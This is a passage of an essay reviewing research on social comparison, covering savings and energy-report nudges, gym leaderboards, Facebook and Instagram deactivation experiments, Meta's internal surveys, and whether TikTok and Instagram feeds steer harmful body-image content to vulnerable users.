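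Evidence from Beshears and colleagues counts against the idea that workers had overestimated how many of their colleagues were saving and relaxed when they learned the truth. The number each worker saw depended partly on chance. One 24-year-old might read about colleagues aged 20 to 24 and another about colleagues aged 20 to 29. If workers were adjusting to what others did, a higher number should have raised enrolment, but each extra percentage point cut it by about 1.8 points. The direction of this effect is what counts against the idea, as its size can't hold for long. A number four points higher would have left nobody enrolling.

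The reaction was concentrated among employees who earned less than the company's median in their state. Beshears and colleagues suggest that the letter reminded these employees of their low standing, or showed them that many colleagues had already managed something they would find hard. The information had no clear average effect in the three other groups, though in two of them there was weak evidence that higher numbers encouraged saving. Bhargava and Manoli found a similar reaction among households entitled to a tax credit, who were less likely to claim it when told that most eligible people did.

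### Saving energy at a cost to oneself

The usual way to judge energy reports is to compare the cost of sending them with the value of the energy saved. This leaves out what it is like to receive one. In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) tried to put that back in. An earlier draft by Allcott and Kessler (2016) sets out the reasoning, which in simplified form is

change in a household's welfare = money saved − comfort and effort given up + change in how it feels about its energy use.

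Suppose, with invented numbers, that a report leads a household to save $10 on gas. Saving the gas costs the household $6 in lost warmth and trouble, and it would have paid $7 to avoid the guilt it felt on reading the report. The programme's managers will count a saving of $10, but the household is $3 worse off. If the report had taught it the same lesson without the guilt, the household would have been $4 better off, with the same meter readings. Guilt used in this way works like a tax on energy that raises no revenue.

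The researchers measured the whole effect at once by asking households what the reports were worth to them. They worked with a utility in New York State that had sent about 10,000 homes up to four reports over a winter. The last report came with a set of choices, such as four more reports plus a cheque for $9, or no reports and a cheque for $10. A household that took the first option valued another year of reports at $1 or more. Other choices let people give up money to stop the reports. The utility acted on the answers, so people had a reason to be honest.

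According to J-PAL's study summary, *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, the average household would pay about $2.80 for another year of energy reports, and one in five would pay at least $9. But 34% would not want the reports even for free, and some of those households would pay to stop receiving them. In a randomly chosen third of the surveys, a reminder that the reports compared people with their neighbours lowered the average valuation by $0.69. Heavier energy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel guilty or pressured, and less likely to say inspired or proud.

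The programme still did more good than harm, by about $0.77 per household. Its benefit would have looked nearly four times as large if the calculation had left out the roughly $2.10 that the average household bore in money, time, discomfort and bad feeling. The researchers can't say how much of the $2.10 was bad feeling. The $0.69 suggests that comparison itself makes the reports less welcome, but it measures the effect of a reminder on people who had already been reading the comparisons all winter.

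### Putting a price on pride and shame

A leaderboard also lets other people see how each person performed. Butera and colleagues measured what being seen is worth to people at each level of performance, in an experiment with 428 members of a YMCA gym network in North Carolina. For one month, an anonymous donor gave the YMCA $2 every time a participant visited. Half of the participants, picked almost entirely at random, also learned that an email at the end of the month would list everyone in their group by name, with their visits and the money they had raised.

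Before the month began, participants considered eleven possible results, from no visits to 23 or more. For each, they said whether they would want to be on the list and how much of an $8 budget they would give up to get that choice. One in ten participants had a chance of having their answers count. If the answers counted, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had offered more than that price got their choice and paid the price, not the amount they had offered. The others kept the $8 and got the opposite of their choice. Exaggerating had no benefit, since it could only commit participants to paying more than their choice was worth to them.

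The prospect of the email raised attendance by about 17%, or 1.2 visits on top of the usual seven. On average, people would have paid up to about $4 to stay off the list after a very poor month and about $4 to be on it after a very good one, counting only results close to what they expected to achieve. They were indifferent to being listed at about three visits, which they had been told was the average for all members. Butera and colleagues applied these valuations to people's actual attendance and estimated that the quarter who attended least lost significantly, the next quarter lost a little and the upper half gained.

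Across all participants, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. But before the experiment, these participants had attended nearly twice as often as the typical member. If the YMCA put everyone on the list, far more people would be worse off, and Butera and colleagues predict a net loss. They also estimate that paying people to attend would probably change behaviour at a lower overall cost.

The shape of the valuations makes this worse. An extra visit improved people's feelings about the list much more at the bottom than at the top. Suppose that one member finishes three visits below the break-even point and loses $3, while another finishes three visits above it and gains $2. Average attendance is exactly at the break-even point, yet between them they are $1 worse off. (These numbers are invented too.)

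Butera and colleagues ran what was in effect a leaderboard. Participants raised money for the Red Cross by repeatedly pressing two keys, and in one round a web page would show their photographs, scores and ranks to the rest of their group. Donations rose by 13% or 14% in all three groups, but the bottom quarter of each group was worse off. Overall, strangers recruited online, whose names did not appear, were better off, Berkeley students roughly broke even, and business students in the same class at Boston University were worse off. Being seen by people one knows may make the shame worse, but the groups also differed in age, pay and whether the page gave names. *Replication Report*, a later check of these three experiments, reproduced their results from the original data.

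These prices reflect the feelings people expected to have, though Butera and colleagues argue that most people know shame and pride well enough to predict them. Adding up dollars can also give poorer people's feelings less weight. A student with $20 to last the week may feel as much shame as a wealthier classmate but offer less to avoid it.

### Letting a model choose who gets the comparison

If some people gain from relative feedback and others lose, a company could try to send it only to those who gain. Knittel and Stolper (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Target Treatment*, tested this on home energy reports from Eversource, a large New England utility. Their data covered about 900,000 households, most of which received reports, while a randomly chosen minority did not. On average, the reports cut a household's electricity use by 9 kWh a month, or 1%.

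They used a method called a causal forest. It splits households into groups by features such as past consumption and home value, looking for splits that separate people who respond strongly to the reports from people who barely respond. It does this thousands of times on different samples and averages the results into a prediction for each household. The researchers trained the model on half of the households and used it to decide who in the other half should get reports. A household qualified if this sum was positive:

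annual benefit = 12 × monthly kWh saved × $0.065 − $7 + what the household would pay for the reports.

Producing a kWh costs society $0.065, including pollution, and a year's reports cost $7. A household that saves the average 9 kWh a month saves society $7.02 a year, which just covers the cost of its reports. Whether the reports are worth sending therefore depends on how the household itself values them.

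The model selected about 66,000 of the 124,000 households in the test half to receive reports, whereas the utility had sent them to 103,000. By this measure, the model's selection produced $2.79 per household, against $0.58 for the utility's. A much simpler rule, based only on how much electricity a household had used before, came within about 10% of the model's result, and the difference could be due to chance.

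The formula counts recipients' welfare, unlike a bandit algorithm rewarded for minutes of use, but large energy savings can outweigh a loss of welfare. A household predicted to save 33 kWh a month contributes almost $26, so it would get the reports even if it would pay $18 a year to avoid them.

The researchers also didn't know what these households would pay. They estimated it from Allcott and Kessler's results in New York, using income, marriage, retirement, home ownership, type of house and credit score. They didn't include how a household compared with its neighbours, although heavier users more often felt guilty or pressured. That comparison mattered a great deal to the predicted savings. The fifth of households with the largest predicted response used about 350 kWh a month more than similar homes, while the fifth with the smallest used about 150 kWh less. So the model tends to send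 comparisons to the people they flatter least, and the estimate of what those people would pay, which is meant to protect them, doesn't account for how unflattering the comparison is.

The formula also appears to count some of the benefit twice. The amount a household will pay for reports already reflects the lower bills it expects, but the formula also adds the full cost of producing the electricity the household saves. Allcott and Kessler avoid this by adding only the reduction in pollution and subtracting the utility's lost profit. Counting the savings twice makes the model favour households that make large cuts even more, regardless of how they feel about being asked.

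Allcott and Kessler also built a targeting model, using valuations from households that had received the reports. They estimate that it would double the programme's welfare gains. In both cases the researchers simulated the targeting with data from past experiments, and no utility put the model into use and updated it with the results. The models were also used only to select who would get a letter. Opower's software picks the "similar" neighbours by a method that the company keeps secret, and that choice affects whether a household looks thrifty or wasteful.

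### What predicts discouragement?

Low rank predicts bad feeling more reliably than it predicts giving up. Heavy energy users felt more guilt and made the largest cuts, whereas low-paid workers who heard about their colleagues' savings became less likely to save. The two groups probably responded differently because almost anyone can switch off an air conditioner, but a low-paid worker may be unable to spare 6% of their pay. If an algorithm learned from energy users that low rank motivates people, a company could do harm by applying that lesson to pensions.

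A wide gap may discourage people mainly when they think they can't close it. Households that consumed far more than their neighbours cut back more than those that consumed slightly more, so the size of the gap alone didn't discourage them. Students gave up after reading essays that they may have thought they could never equal. None of these experiments varied the size of the gap separately from people's ability to close it, so we can't be sure.

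Public display makes being at the bottom worse, judging by what people there would pay to avoid it. But Butera and colleagues compared a public list with no list, so some of the loss, and some of the gain in attendance, might remain if each member learned her own rank privately.

Being unable to opt out is different because it keeps people in a comparison they already dislike, without making it more discouraging. A formal right to leave may not help many of them. Few customers cancel their energy reports, though a third of those in the New York study would have preferred not to get them. Many may not know they can cancel. Leaving a public leaderboard can also look like admitting to a poor score. Butera and colleagues let chance decide most people's inclusion in the list so that nobody could read much into a missing name.

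Asking people to opt in is also flawed, because people can overestimate how well they will do. The gym members expected to attend more often than they did. People who expect a good month will want to be on the list, so many of those who end up in the bottom quarter would have gladly signed up.

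## Do social media feeds harm users through comparison?

Unlike a home energy report, which contains a single comparison known to the utility, a social media feed mixes comparisons with news, jokes, arguments and friends' messages. If someone feels better after leaving Facebook, any of these could be the reason. To blame comparison, researchers have to show that using the platform lowers wellbeing and that it does so through comparison, and they have better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

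### When Facebook came to college

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before it opened to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They collected the arrival dates for 775 colleges and combined them with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey that ran from 2000 to 2008. Their method, known as difference-in-differences, works like this:

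effect of Facebook = change at colleges that got it − change over the same period at colleges still waiting.

If a score for poor mental health rises by 0.10 standard deviations at a college that gets Facebook and by 0.02 at one that is still waiting, the estimated effect is 0.08 standard deviations. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the colleges and anything that affects all students equally, such as a recession. It can't remove a trend that would have affected one college more than the other even without Facebook.

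Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They equate this to a rise from 25% to 27% in the share of students with depression according to the PHQ-9. The survey didn't record who used Facebook, but the first hundred colleges to get it had about 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates by September 2005. The estimate therefore describes the effect on a campus where most students join, including any effect on the few who don't.

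Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, doubts that the colleges were similar enough to compare. The earliest group included places like Harvard and Duke, and the last included many community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students in the earliest group had worse mental health, by about as much as Facebook's estimated effect. The result also depends on including both groups. Without the earliest colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 with a standard error of 0.040, which is compatible with no effect.

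Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could bias the estimate downwards, since its students were at higher risk and had had Facebook the longest. That may explain why the estimate shrinks, but it doesn't show that mental health would have followed the same path among Harvard and community college students without Facebook. Eckles argues that a difference in underlying risk makes this less likely. A separate analysis avoids the problem by comparing students at the same college, at the same time, who had had access for different numbers of semesters. Here too, students with longer access had worse mental health. The harm is plausible, but its size is less certain than the headline figure suggests.

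### Paying people to leave

Researchers can test Facebook's effect on wellbeing by paying randomly chosen people to stop using it. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) summarises seven earlier experiments in which people stayed off social media for at least a week. The improvements in wellbeing ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 standard deviations. Both extremes came from one-week studies of about 150 people, which is too few to measure a small effect. The average across all seven, weighted towards the more precise studies, was 0.11.

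Allcott and colleagues then ran two much larger experiments with American adults who used Facebook or Instagram for at least 15 minutes a day. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The rest got $25 to stay off for only the first of those weeks. In surveys before and after, participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

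| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main sample | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Change in time on the platform's phone app (minutes a day) | −37 | −20 |
| Change in time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | −9 | No clear change |

These effects reflect five extra weeks away, since everyone had agreed to leave for the first week. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Happiness rose by 0.053 points on the original five-point scale, equivalent to five in every hundred people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as mindfulness and cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, more than four times the Facebook effect.

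The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance. Judging by the published precision, the true effect for these participants is probably between about 0.03 and 0.09. The Instagram result is less certain. It was significant on its own (*p* = 0.016), but not after the researchers corrected for testing 61 planned outcomes, most of them political.

The timing of the final survey may have diluted the effects slightly, though controlling for the date of response made little difference. Meta, which owns both platforms, switched the accounts back on when the survey opened on 4 November, and people could answer until 18 November. Someone who answered on the last day was describing a four-week period but had been off the platform for only two of those weeks.

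Participants who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the freed time to other apps, including four minutes a day to Instagram. Those who left Instagram moved all of it, with a few minutes each going to apps such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. These figures come from the roughly one quarter of participants who let the researchers track their phones and had nearly complete data. If leaving Instagram made users feel better, it was probably because Instagram was worse for them than whatever replaced it, not because they were seeing more of their friends in person.

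The participants weren't typical users either. Meta invited 10.6 million people to the Facebook experiment, and fewer than 1% took part, all of them willing to leave Facebook for $25 a week. People who couldn't imagine a week without it probably refused. Weighting the sample to match Facebook's users by race, education, political party and use can't fully correct for that.

Several of the researchers worked for Meta, although the outside academics took no pay, controlled the analysis and could publish whatever they found. The project's independent evaluator called this arrangement "independence by permission". UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) criticises a later study, apparently from the same partnership, for relying entirely on Meta's own measuring tools. That criticism applies less to the emotional-state results, because NORC, an outside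 research organisation, ran the surveys. But only Meta could have invited ten million of its users, and it could decline to do so again.

### A small average, and who is behind it

Effects of this size haven't settled the argument about social media and young people. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Candice Odgers disagree: Haidt has called social media a major cause of mental illness among teenage girls, while Odgers has questioned whether it is behind the rise in mental illness. Both sides can find support in the 2025 experiments. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of participants aged 18 to 24, but only by about a sixth of the 0.37 standard deviations by which psychological distress worsened among Americans of that age between 2008 and 2022.

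But the effect of five weeks away on an adult whose friends all stay may be a poor guide to how fifteen years of Instagram affected a generation. A teenager who leaves alone may miss invitations and jokes that she wouldn't miss if everybody left. The college study captures effects on a whole community. Braghieri and colleagues use it to estimate that Facebook accounts for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, though they say this requires strong assumptions. The estimate also relies on the contested 0.085 figure and applies it to a platform that has since changed greatly.

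Experiments that change a feed but leave people on the platform give sceptics more support. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, described earlier, tested alternative rankings for six months and found no detectable change in wellbeing. The result applies only to those rankings, though, and the people who used them still saw social media every day.

Some evidence suggests that the small average hides larger effects on some users. The college study used age, sex and other fixed characteristics to predict students' risk of mental illness. Among the fifth of students most at risk, Facebook's arrival raised an index of diagnoses, therapy and medication for depression by 0.063 standard deviations, about four times as much as among the fifth least at risk. In the 2025 experiments, women aged 18 to 24 gained most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for older women and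 for men were less than half as large. This fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers hadn't specified the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups could be chance (*p* = 0.062). People over 35 gained more from leaving Facebook than younger people did.

The evidence is less consistent on whether unhappy or heavy users gain more from leaving social media. A 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues found that people who felt worse to begin with benefited more from leaving Facebook. The 2025 experiment, with over ten times as many people, found no clear difference by how people felt at the start or by how much they used the platforms, although heavier users were giving up more. Perhaps time on the app matters less than what people see there, or perhaps the most troubled heavy users never signed up for the experiment.

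Studies without random assignment link heavy use to worse outcomes. American school districts that are suing Meta and other companies cite one such result in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Teenagers who spent three to six hours a day on social media had a 60% higher relative risk of problems such as anxiety and depression a year later, and those who spent more than six hours had a 78% higher risk. But unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. In 2020, an Instagram researcher drew a diagram of a loop in which problematic use worsens mental health and poor mental health leads to more problematic use. Allcott and colleagues tried the usual non-experimental methods on their own data, and the estimates were sometimes too high, too low or in the wrong direction.

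The 2025 experiments included no participants under 18, so they provide no direct evidence about the age group at the centre of the public debate.

### Is comparison the reason?

Braghieri and colleagues looked for signs of social comparison by examining which students suffered and what students came to believe. Facebook's arrival affected students more if they lived off campus or had credit card debt, both of which might make other people's lives look better than their own. The estimates also suggested larger effects on students who were overweight, had jobs or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, but these were less certain.

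Students also raised their estimates of how much their classmates drank. Their own reported drinking hardly changed, and these estimates became, if anything, less accurate. The researchers conclude that students mistook a flattering selection of party photographs and posts for ordinary life. The students in Rogers and Feller's course may have similarly mistaken exceptional essays for typical ones.

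This evidence is suggestive, but nobody asked the students whether they had compared themselves with anyone. A student who lives off campus may suffer because her classmates organise events on Facebook and forget to invite her. That would be exclusion rather than comparison, even if seeing the photographs made it worse. Beliefs about drinking are also only an indirect measure of beliefs about who is happier or more popular. The main rival explanation, that Facebook distracted students from their work, has weak support. The share who reported problems with the internet or computer games rose by about 5%, which could be due to chance.

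For *Social Comparison and Facebook* (2020), Burke, Cheng and de Gant, who worked at Facebook, surveyed 37,729 people in 18 countries in November 2018. They matched the answers to records of what each person had seen and done on Facebook over the previous four weeks, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories of their own use. Four questions measured how often people compared themselves with others on Facebook, including how often they felt worse afterwards. The average answer fell between "rarely" and "sometimes", but 7.5% of people averaged "often" or "always".

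| One standard deviation more of this | Change in frequency of comparison (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Facebook friends | +0.10 |
| Positive language in posts and comments seen | +0.09 |
| Share of posts seen with 20 or more likes or reactions | +0.06 |
| Share of posts seen that came from people, not organisations | +0.05 |
| Time on Facebook | +0.02 |
| Negative language in posts and comments seen | −0.07 |

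What people saw was more strongly associated with comparison than how long they spent on the site, as we would expect if comparison depends on whose lives appear in the feed. But the associations are all small, and Burke and colleagues couldn't tell cause from effect. Friends' good news may prompt comparison, or people who compare themselves a lot may choose successful friends and linger over their posts. The ranking may then show them more of those posts. The study also didn't measure depression or general wellbeing, so it links the feed to comparison but doesn't show how much harm the comparison does.

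One in five people surveyed remembered a post from the past two weeks that had made them feel worse about their own lives. Of this group, 29% felt "quite a bit" or "a great deal" worse (about 6% of everyone surveyed), and 37% said the feeling had lasted a day or more. But only about half wished they hadn't seen the post, and nearly a third felt very or extremely happy for the person who had written it. A feed that hid every post of this kind would remove some that people were glad to have seen.

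The same researchers found that these patterns vary by country. *Country differences in social comparison on social media* (2020) reports that a person's country predicted the frequency of social comparison better than age, gender and Facebook activity combined. Seeing friends' posts with high like counts was associated with more comparison only in some countries. An explanation based on studies of American college students may therefore not hold in Mexico, where people reported much less comparison than Americans did.

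### The feed experiment that went the other way

In 2014 Kramer and colleagues published an experiment in which Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' positive posts. Those users then wrote less positively themselves. Psychologists call this emotional contagion, because people seem to catch the mood of those around them. If friends' good news made people feel inferior, seeing less of it should have cheered them up.

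The experiment poses a problem for a simple comparison account because it changed the feed, whereas Burke and colleagues only observed it. If both contagion and comparison affected what people wrote, contagion had the stronger effect.

What users write may not reflect what they feel. A user whose feed is full of good news may write cheerfully because everyone else does, and someone who feels worse after seeing a friend's marathon medal may still comment "Congratulations!" Burke and colleagues' respondents often felt worse about themselves and happy for the other person at the same time, and a comment would probably show only the happiness. Positive posts are also an imprecise measure of upward comparisons. A joke or a birthday greeting is positive without making anyone look better off, so an experiment that removes positive posts removes much more than news of holidays and promotions. The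 experiment is evidence against the idea that good news in general depresses people, but it doesn't show whether particular kinds do.

### What Instagram's own surveys found

Meta has surveyed teenagers about comparison many times, and the school districts quote the results at length. In a 2019 survey of 2,503 Instagram users aged 13 to 17, one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram. A survey of more than 50,000 users found that 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with others' on the app. About a third of the girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect there, compared with just under a quarter of users overall.

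Estimates of how many users experience negative social comparison depend heavily on the question asked. According to one internal presentation, 66% of teenage girls on Instagram experienced it. In a survey of 100,000 users of all kinds, about one in ten experienced it often or always. Both figures could be right, since the first includes girls who experienced it only occasionally.

More importantly, these surveys ask people to work out causes for themselves. A girl can probably tell that a photograph made her feel ugly, but she can't know how she would feel about her looks if she had never had Instagram, because she would still have school, television and her friends' phones. And if one in five teenagers feels worse because of the app, its average effect also depends on the other four, some of whom may feel better. One Meta researcher, annoyed by the company's response when the surveys leaked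 in 2021, accepted that Meta had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility for bad experiences that the company could do more to limit.

The surveys show that many teenagers find comparison on Instagram unpleasant and think the app contributes to it, whatever the average effect turns out to be. This is consistent with the larger benefit for young women in the 2025 Instagram experiment, though those women were adults and weren't asked about comparison.

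### Project Mercury

Meta started an experiment that measured both wellbeing and comparison. According to the school districts' filing, Meta began planning it in late 2019 under the code name Project Mercury. It intended to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as normal. It would then combine surveys by the research firm Nielsen with records of participants' phone use. In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. Internally, it blamed the result on participants' exposure to the "existing media narrative around the company".

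Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Nick Clegg, then a senior public policy executive, asked whether Meta could really claim that the effect was all due to media conditioning.

When the filing became public in November 2025, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management. He also accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. In later posts reported by Firstpost, Stone said the study reflected the attitudes of people who already believed Facebook was bad for them.

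If Meta chose at random who would leave Facebook, people with a low opinion of it should have been about as common among those who left as among those who stayed. Their opinions could then bias the comparison only by changing how they answered after a week away. A woman who expects a break to do her good may look for signs that it has, and report feeling calmer when she feels much the same. Researchers can't rule this out with a placebo, because people know when they have left Facebook.

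The same problem affects every deactivation experiment. Allcott and colleagues reduced it by having both groups leave for at least a week, so that everyone had agreed to quit and knew what the study involved. They acknowledge that expectations may still have influenced the answers. Mercury's planned comparison group would have kept using the apps, so expectations could have differed more between its groups. Even so, Meta could have investigated the problem instead of stopping. It could have asked people beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them, then checked whether only those who thought so reported feeling better. It could also have given the comparison group something else to give up. The pilot results date from September 2020, the month Meta began deactivating accounts for the much larger election experiment, so the company evidently didn't regard deactivation as useless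 in general.

The reported fall in comparison may reflect how Mercury's questions were worded. Burke and colleagues began each survey question about comparison with the words "On Facebook". If Mercury's questions were worded similarly, people who had spent the week away from Facebook would almost have had to report less comparison, however often they compared themselves with colleagues or neighbours. Even a real fall in comparison would not show that it caused the other improvements. People might have compared themselves less because they were less depressed, as the diary studies would suggest, or both changes might have followed from better sleep.

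The filing doesn't say how many people took part in the pilots or how large the effects were, and the underlying documents were not public when the filing appeared. Lawyers for one side also chose what to quote. The pilots' results are in the same direction as those of the larger experiments, which makes them harder to dismiss as a product of bad press. But without the numbers, nobody outside the case can tell whether comparison fell slightly or substantially.

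### What leaving takes away

When someone leaves Facebook, the change in her mood combines the effects of everything she gives up, including old classmates' wedding photographs and the habit of checking her phone in bed. Suppose that comparisons on the feed lower mood by 0.15 standard deviations and contact with friends raises it by 0.09 (both numbers are invented). Leaving would then improve mood by 0.06, the figure in the 2025 Facebook experiment. The result would be the same if comparisons and contact with friends had no effect and political arguments lowered mood by 0.06.

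Allcott and colleagues could check only indirectly whether the election was behind the effect. They found no sign that it was, since people who were more involved in politics didn't benefit significantly more from leaving. They had no such check for comparison. Participants could also keep using Messenger and WhatsApp, so the experiment reduced their exposure to the feed more than their private contact with friends.

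Leaving one platform doesn't remove all comparisons. A young woman who replaces twenty minutes of Instagram with TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube may see new people who look better than she does. If her mood improves, she may be making fewer or less painful comparisons, or something unrelated to comparison may have changed. If it doesn't improve, Instagram's comparisons could still have been harmful, because the ones that replaced them may be just as bad.

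Deactivation experiments are even less informative about the effect of personalisation, because they compare a feed chosen by software with no feed at all. The college study comes closer to isolating the effect of a platform without personalisation, since Facebook had no ranked feed in 2004 and students had to look up one another's profiles. If comparison did make those students more depressed, it did so without an algorithm choosing whom they compared themselves with.

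## Does personalisation send more harmful comparisons to vulnerable users?

Early Facebook users had to look up the classmates they compared themselves with. TikTok picks most of the videos its users see and adapts its choices to their responses. This could harm insecure people most. Suppose a teenager who dislikes her body lingers over a video of a very thin model. The software treats the extra seconds as interest and shows her more like it. She compares herself with the people in them and feels worse about her body, which makes her linger over the next ones.

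Researchers have tested every link in this loop, but some much better than others.

| Link | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Insecure users linger over idealised bodies | Interviews, surveys and records of likes, but little data on watch time |
| Lingering brings more of the same | Test accounts that vary only how long they watch |
| Seeing more of it makes people less happy with their bodies | Short randomised experiments |
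| Feeling worse leads to more lingering | Very few studies over time, with unclear results |

A slight difference between two users can produce very different feeds even if nobody's mood changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of a new user's videos show idealised bodies, and that the software sets each day's mix in proportion to the time she spent on each kind of video the day before. If she watches body videos 20% longer than others, the odds of seeing one (their share divided by everything else's) grow by 20% a day:

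odds after *n* days = starting odds × 1.2ⁿ.

Body videos make up about 25% of her feed after ten days and 67% after twenty. They stay at 5% for someone who watches every video for the same amount of time. Real feeds are more complicated and keep mixing in other material, but the example shows how body videos can come to dominate a feed even when the user isn't unusually interested in them.

### What TikTok delivered to people with eating disorders

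The most direct evidence on what vulnerable people see comes from TikTok records that they downloaded from the app themselves. *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders, mostly anorexia, and 49 healthy people. The study used hashtags to identify videos about appearance, dieting and exercise, and "toxic" videos that promote eating disorders. Hashtags make it practical to sort a million videos, but a fixed list misses videos without tags and those whose makers misspell a tag to get past moderators.

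The abstract, quoted in *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, reports that people with eating disorders received 146% more appearance videos than healthy people, 142% more exercise videos, 335% more dieting videos and 4,343% more toxic videos. The last figure, about 44 times as many, is so high partly because healthy people hardly ever saw toxic videos. Such videos were also uncommon in the feeds of people with eating disorders. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied what appears to be the same 42 people with a broader set of hashtags, found that pro-eating-disorder videos made up 1.2% of the average feed, or 39 videos a month.

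The two groups differed much less in what they liked than in what they were shown. In a later review, *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) write that people with eating disorders were slightly more likely to engage actively with dieting videos but much more likely to be shown them. Both groups used TikTok about equally, so heavier use can't explain why one group was shown more of them.

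The study compared likes, not watch time, so it doesn't show that TikTok pushed these videos on people who had no wish to see them. A woman with anorexia might watch a "what I eat in a day" video three times and never like it, because she is ashamed of watching or doesn't enjoy it. The researchers suspect that TikTok responds mostly to passive signals such as watch time. If so, the feed could be following each user's attention closely even though the gap in likes is small.

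The study also found that people whose feeds leaned further towards these videos had more severe symptoms. This may largely reflect the difference between participants with eating disorders and healthy participants. Among the 42 people with eating disorders, the 2026 analysis found almost no correlation between symptoms and the number (−0.01) or share (0.08) of pro-eating-disorder videos in their feeds. With so few people, though, the analysis had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was 0.41 or stronger.

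### What Instagram showed unhappy teenagers

Meta has studied the same question on Instagram, with more people and a more careful review of the posts. During the 2023–24 school year, it asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what each teenager had seen over three months. Reuters described Meta's internal document on the study in October 2025, in a report that Deccan Chronicle ran in full as *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

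The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent" posts, which prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, these made up 10.5% of the posts they saw, compared with 3.3% for the other teenagers. These 223 teenagers also saw more posts in categories that Meta calls mature themes, risky behaviour, harm and cruelty, and suffering, which together made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the others. Whatever produced the gap therefore affected more than posts about bodies or posts that invite comparison.

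Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction of these findings", since teenagers who felt bad might have been looking for such posts. They also grouped teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, not by how insecure they had been beforehand. Two equally confident girls could have ended up in different groups because one happened to see more of these posts and felt worse. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the posts' effect on teenagers rather than from vulnerable teenagers being shown more of them.

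Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles psychologically vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The study fits that idea, but Instagram may not need to identify which teenagers are vulnerable. Software can show an insecure teenager a harmful post because it predicts that she will watch, without classifying her as insecure or the post as harmful. Meta's existing screening tools, built to catch violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive posts that the researchers thought might be unsuitable for teenagers.

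Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed that the company was committed to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He also said Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content that teenagers saw on Instagram since July 2025. That reduction may not cover the posts in the study, most of which broke no rules.

### What a scripted account can and cannot reveal

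Researchers can use automated accounts to test how a feed responds when a user lingers on a video. Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran 30 new TikTok accounts for the first week of January 2026 and collected 8,727 videos. On the first day, every account searched for phrases about depression. Half expressed distress ("I feel depressed and lonely") and half asked for help ("depression help"). After that, a language model assessed each video and set how long the account watched it, following one of three rules. No account liked a video or followed anyone.

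| Watching rule | Share of feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Watch mental health videos for about 32 seconds, others for about 7 | About 45% |
| Watch everything for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% |
| Watch mental health videos for about 7 seconds, others for about 32 | 11–13% |

Because only the watching rule differed between these groups, the audit is good evidence that lingering on a video is enough to bring more videos like it. The opening search had little effect on how many mental health videos an account received, but it affected their content. Among accounts that lingered, those whose search asked for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and the reverse was true for those whose search expressed distress. Every group received some harmful videos, including some about suicide or self-harm.

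The audit concerned mental health rather than bodies, and the language model was only moderately accurate at telling harmful videos from others. The audit also exaggerated the difference in viewing behaviour. An insecure teenager may linger over a thin model for a few extra seconds, but the script lingered for 25. Jamie and colleagues conclude that one search has a lasting effect on a feed, since even accounts that avoided the topic kept receiving it. That conclusion is harder to judge, because every account made the search and some mental health videos probably reach everyone.

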